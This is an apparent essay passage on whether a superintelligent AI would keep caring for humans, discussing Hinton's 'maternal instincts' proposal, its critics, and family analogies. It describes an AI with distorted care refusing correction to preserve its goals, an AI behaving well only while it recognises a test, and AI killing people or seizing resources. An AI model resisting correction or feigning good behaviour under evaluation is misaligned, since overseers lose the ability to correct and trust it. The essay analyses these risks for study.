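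Trade also depends on the stronger party not taking what it wants by force. In *Comparative advantage and AI*, an online discussion, one contributor argues that a superintelligent AI would probably need less time and effort to kill people, or take their resources, than to get useful mental work out of them. This is speculation, since nobody can measure the time and effort involved yet. Still, the economic argument is incomplete unless it compares the gains from trade with the gains from taking everything.

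Something can also survive when it is neither useful nor worth its upkeep. According to *But why would the AI kill us*, the remaining horses are here because some people like having them around. The essay accepts that humans would be safe with an AI that cared about them in this way, but says nobody yet knows how to build one. Humans who could no longer earn a living would need either secure property or an AI that cared about them.

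### An AI that cares like a mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, casts AI as the parent. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton told a conference in August 2025 that tech companies should give AI "maternal instincts". Hinton argued that a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. According to Egan (2026) in *Godfather of AI*, he thinks people will need something like this because they won't be able to contain superintelligent AI by outthinking it.

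A newborn can't gather food or mind anyone's children, so care of this kind doesn't depend on present usefulness. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, likewise says that care in general needs no bargain or repayment, because carers extend their own interests to include those of the person they look after. She proposes that humans be the carers, helping AI systems develop goals of their own as parents help children, but her description of care would fit Hinton's AI mothers too.

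In evolutionary terms, however, babies do offer a return, because they may grow up and have children. Humans would not carry on an AI's lineage, so evolution gives us no more reason to expect motherly AI than dutiful AI. Hinton wants developers to build in a motherly disposition, so his proposal doesn't depend on evolution.

Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that mothers may have no maternal instinct. Many don't bond with their babies at once, and research suggests the bond often develops over time. This is a fair criticism of the word "instinct", but a learned bond could still be a model for training AI. A more serious problem is that human mothers learn to bond with brains altered by pregnancy and parenthood, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be in an AI.

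A motherly AI might also leave people with little say in their own lives. A baby's crying can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where they live and what the baby eats. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, Hinton wrote on one of his slides that AI should want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential". Berggruen's filial piety is better in this respect, because a respectful child takes account of what a parent wants. If a daughter feeds her old father well but ignores his wishes, she gives him only the kind of care that Confucius thought people also gave to dogs and horses.

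Hinton has an answer to the worry that AI might modify itself to stop caring about people. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) describes a talk in October 2026 in which he compared a caring AI to a mother whose baby is crying. She might wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI that cared about people would likewise foresee that they would be worse off if it stopped caring, which would give it a reason not to change.

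This argument works only if the AI's care for people is strong enough to decide the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a slight preference for human freedom would survive once an AI began to reflect on itself and modify itself. An AI whose care was distorted would also preserve it by the same reasoning. If it wanted to keep everyone alive, even against their will, it would foresee that some people would die if it stopped wanting this, and would refuse to be corrected.

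Hinton has called his proposal the best he can do so far. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligent system would put human safety first.

### What families can tell us about AI

Human families show that care can continue after a parent has stopped being useful. The !Kung looked after frail relatives, and some Americans gave more help to affectionate mothers who had become disabled. So AI wouldn't necessarily abandon humans just because it no longer needed them. But human care rests on attachments, norms and an evolutionary history that AI doesn't share, and even with these, some societies left frail old people to die. We can't use the share of children who support their parents to estimate how likely an AI would be to support us.

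Research on families suggests how to look for care in AI. A daughter's motives are hard to judge while her mother still minds the grandchildren. Today's AI systems are in a similar position, because people can still reward them, retrain them and switch them off. An AI's kindness to people who have this power is weak evidence of how it would treat people who lack it. A better test would have the AI deal with people who seemed to have nothing to offer it and no way to punish it.

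Such a test works only if the AI believes the situation is real. In his October talk, Hinton warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. An AI that recognised a test might behave well only until the test was over. Until people had really lost the power to correct the AI, they couldn't be sure it had no reason to pretend, and by then they couldn't act on what they learned.
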